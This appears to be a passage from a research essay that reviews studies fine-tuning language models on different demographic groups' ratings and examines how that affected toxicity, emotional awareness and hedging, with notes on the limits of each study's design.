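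In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues used nearly the right design but measured outcomes other than hedging. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of one demographic group at a time. Training on liberals' ratings made answers slightly more emotionally aware than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on women's ratings made them slightly less toxic than training on men's. Raters within each group agreed only modestly about toxicity, so each model had still learned from conflicting judgments.

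Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement across the whole population. Keeping every rating lowered their toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, and taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. But raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so the model trained on unanimous answers probably had much less data to learn from, which makes its weak result poor evidence about the effect of removing disagreement.

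Zhao and colleagues measured a form of hedging by scoring how far their 13 groups' models avoided giving a plain assessment when people described a personal conflict and asked who was in the wrong. Fine-tuning on a group's preferred replies made the models more direct in every case, by more than a point on a five-point scale. Direct preference optimization changed directness very little, and the choice of group had no detectable effect on directness in those models.

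The researchers had removed hedged replies from the training data, which probably explains both results. Models that imitated only replies that took a position became more direct. With direct preference optimization, both replies in each pair took a position, so the model learned which side to take but little about whether to take one.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model on all the groups together. Even if they had, the model could not have learned that people preferred a hedged reply, because none of the pairs contained one. To complete the test, researchers would have to put hedged replies back and find out how each group ranks them against the committed ones. Stray and colleagues' ratings already provide rough rankings on 20 issues, grouped by people's actual positions.
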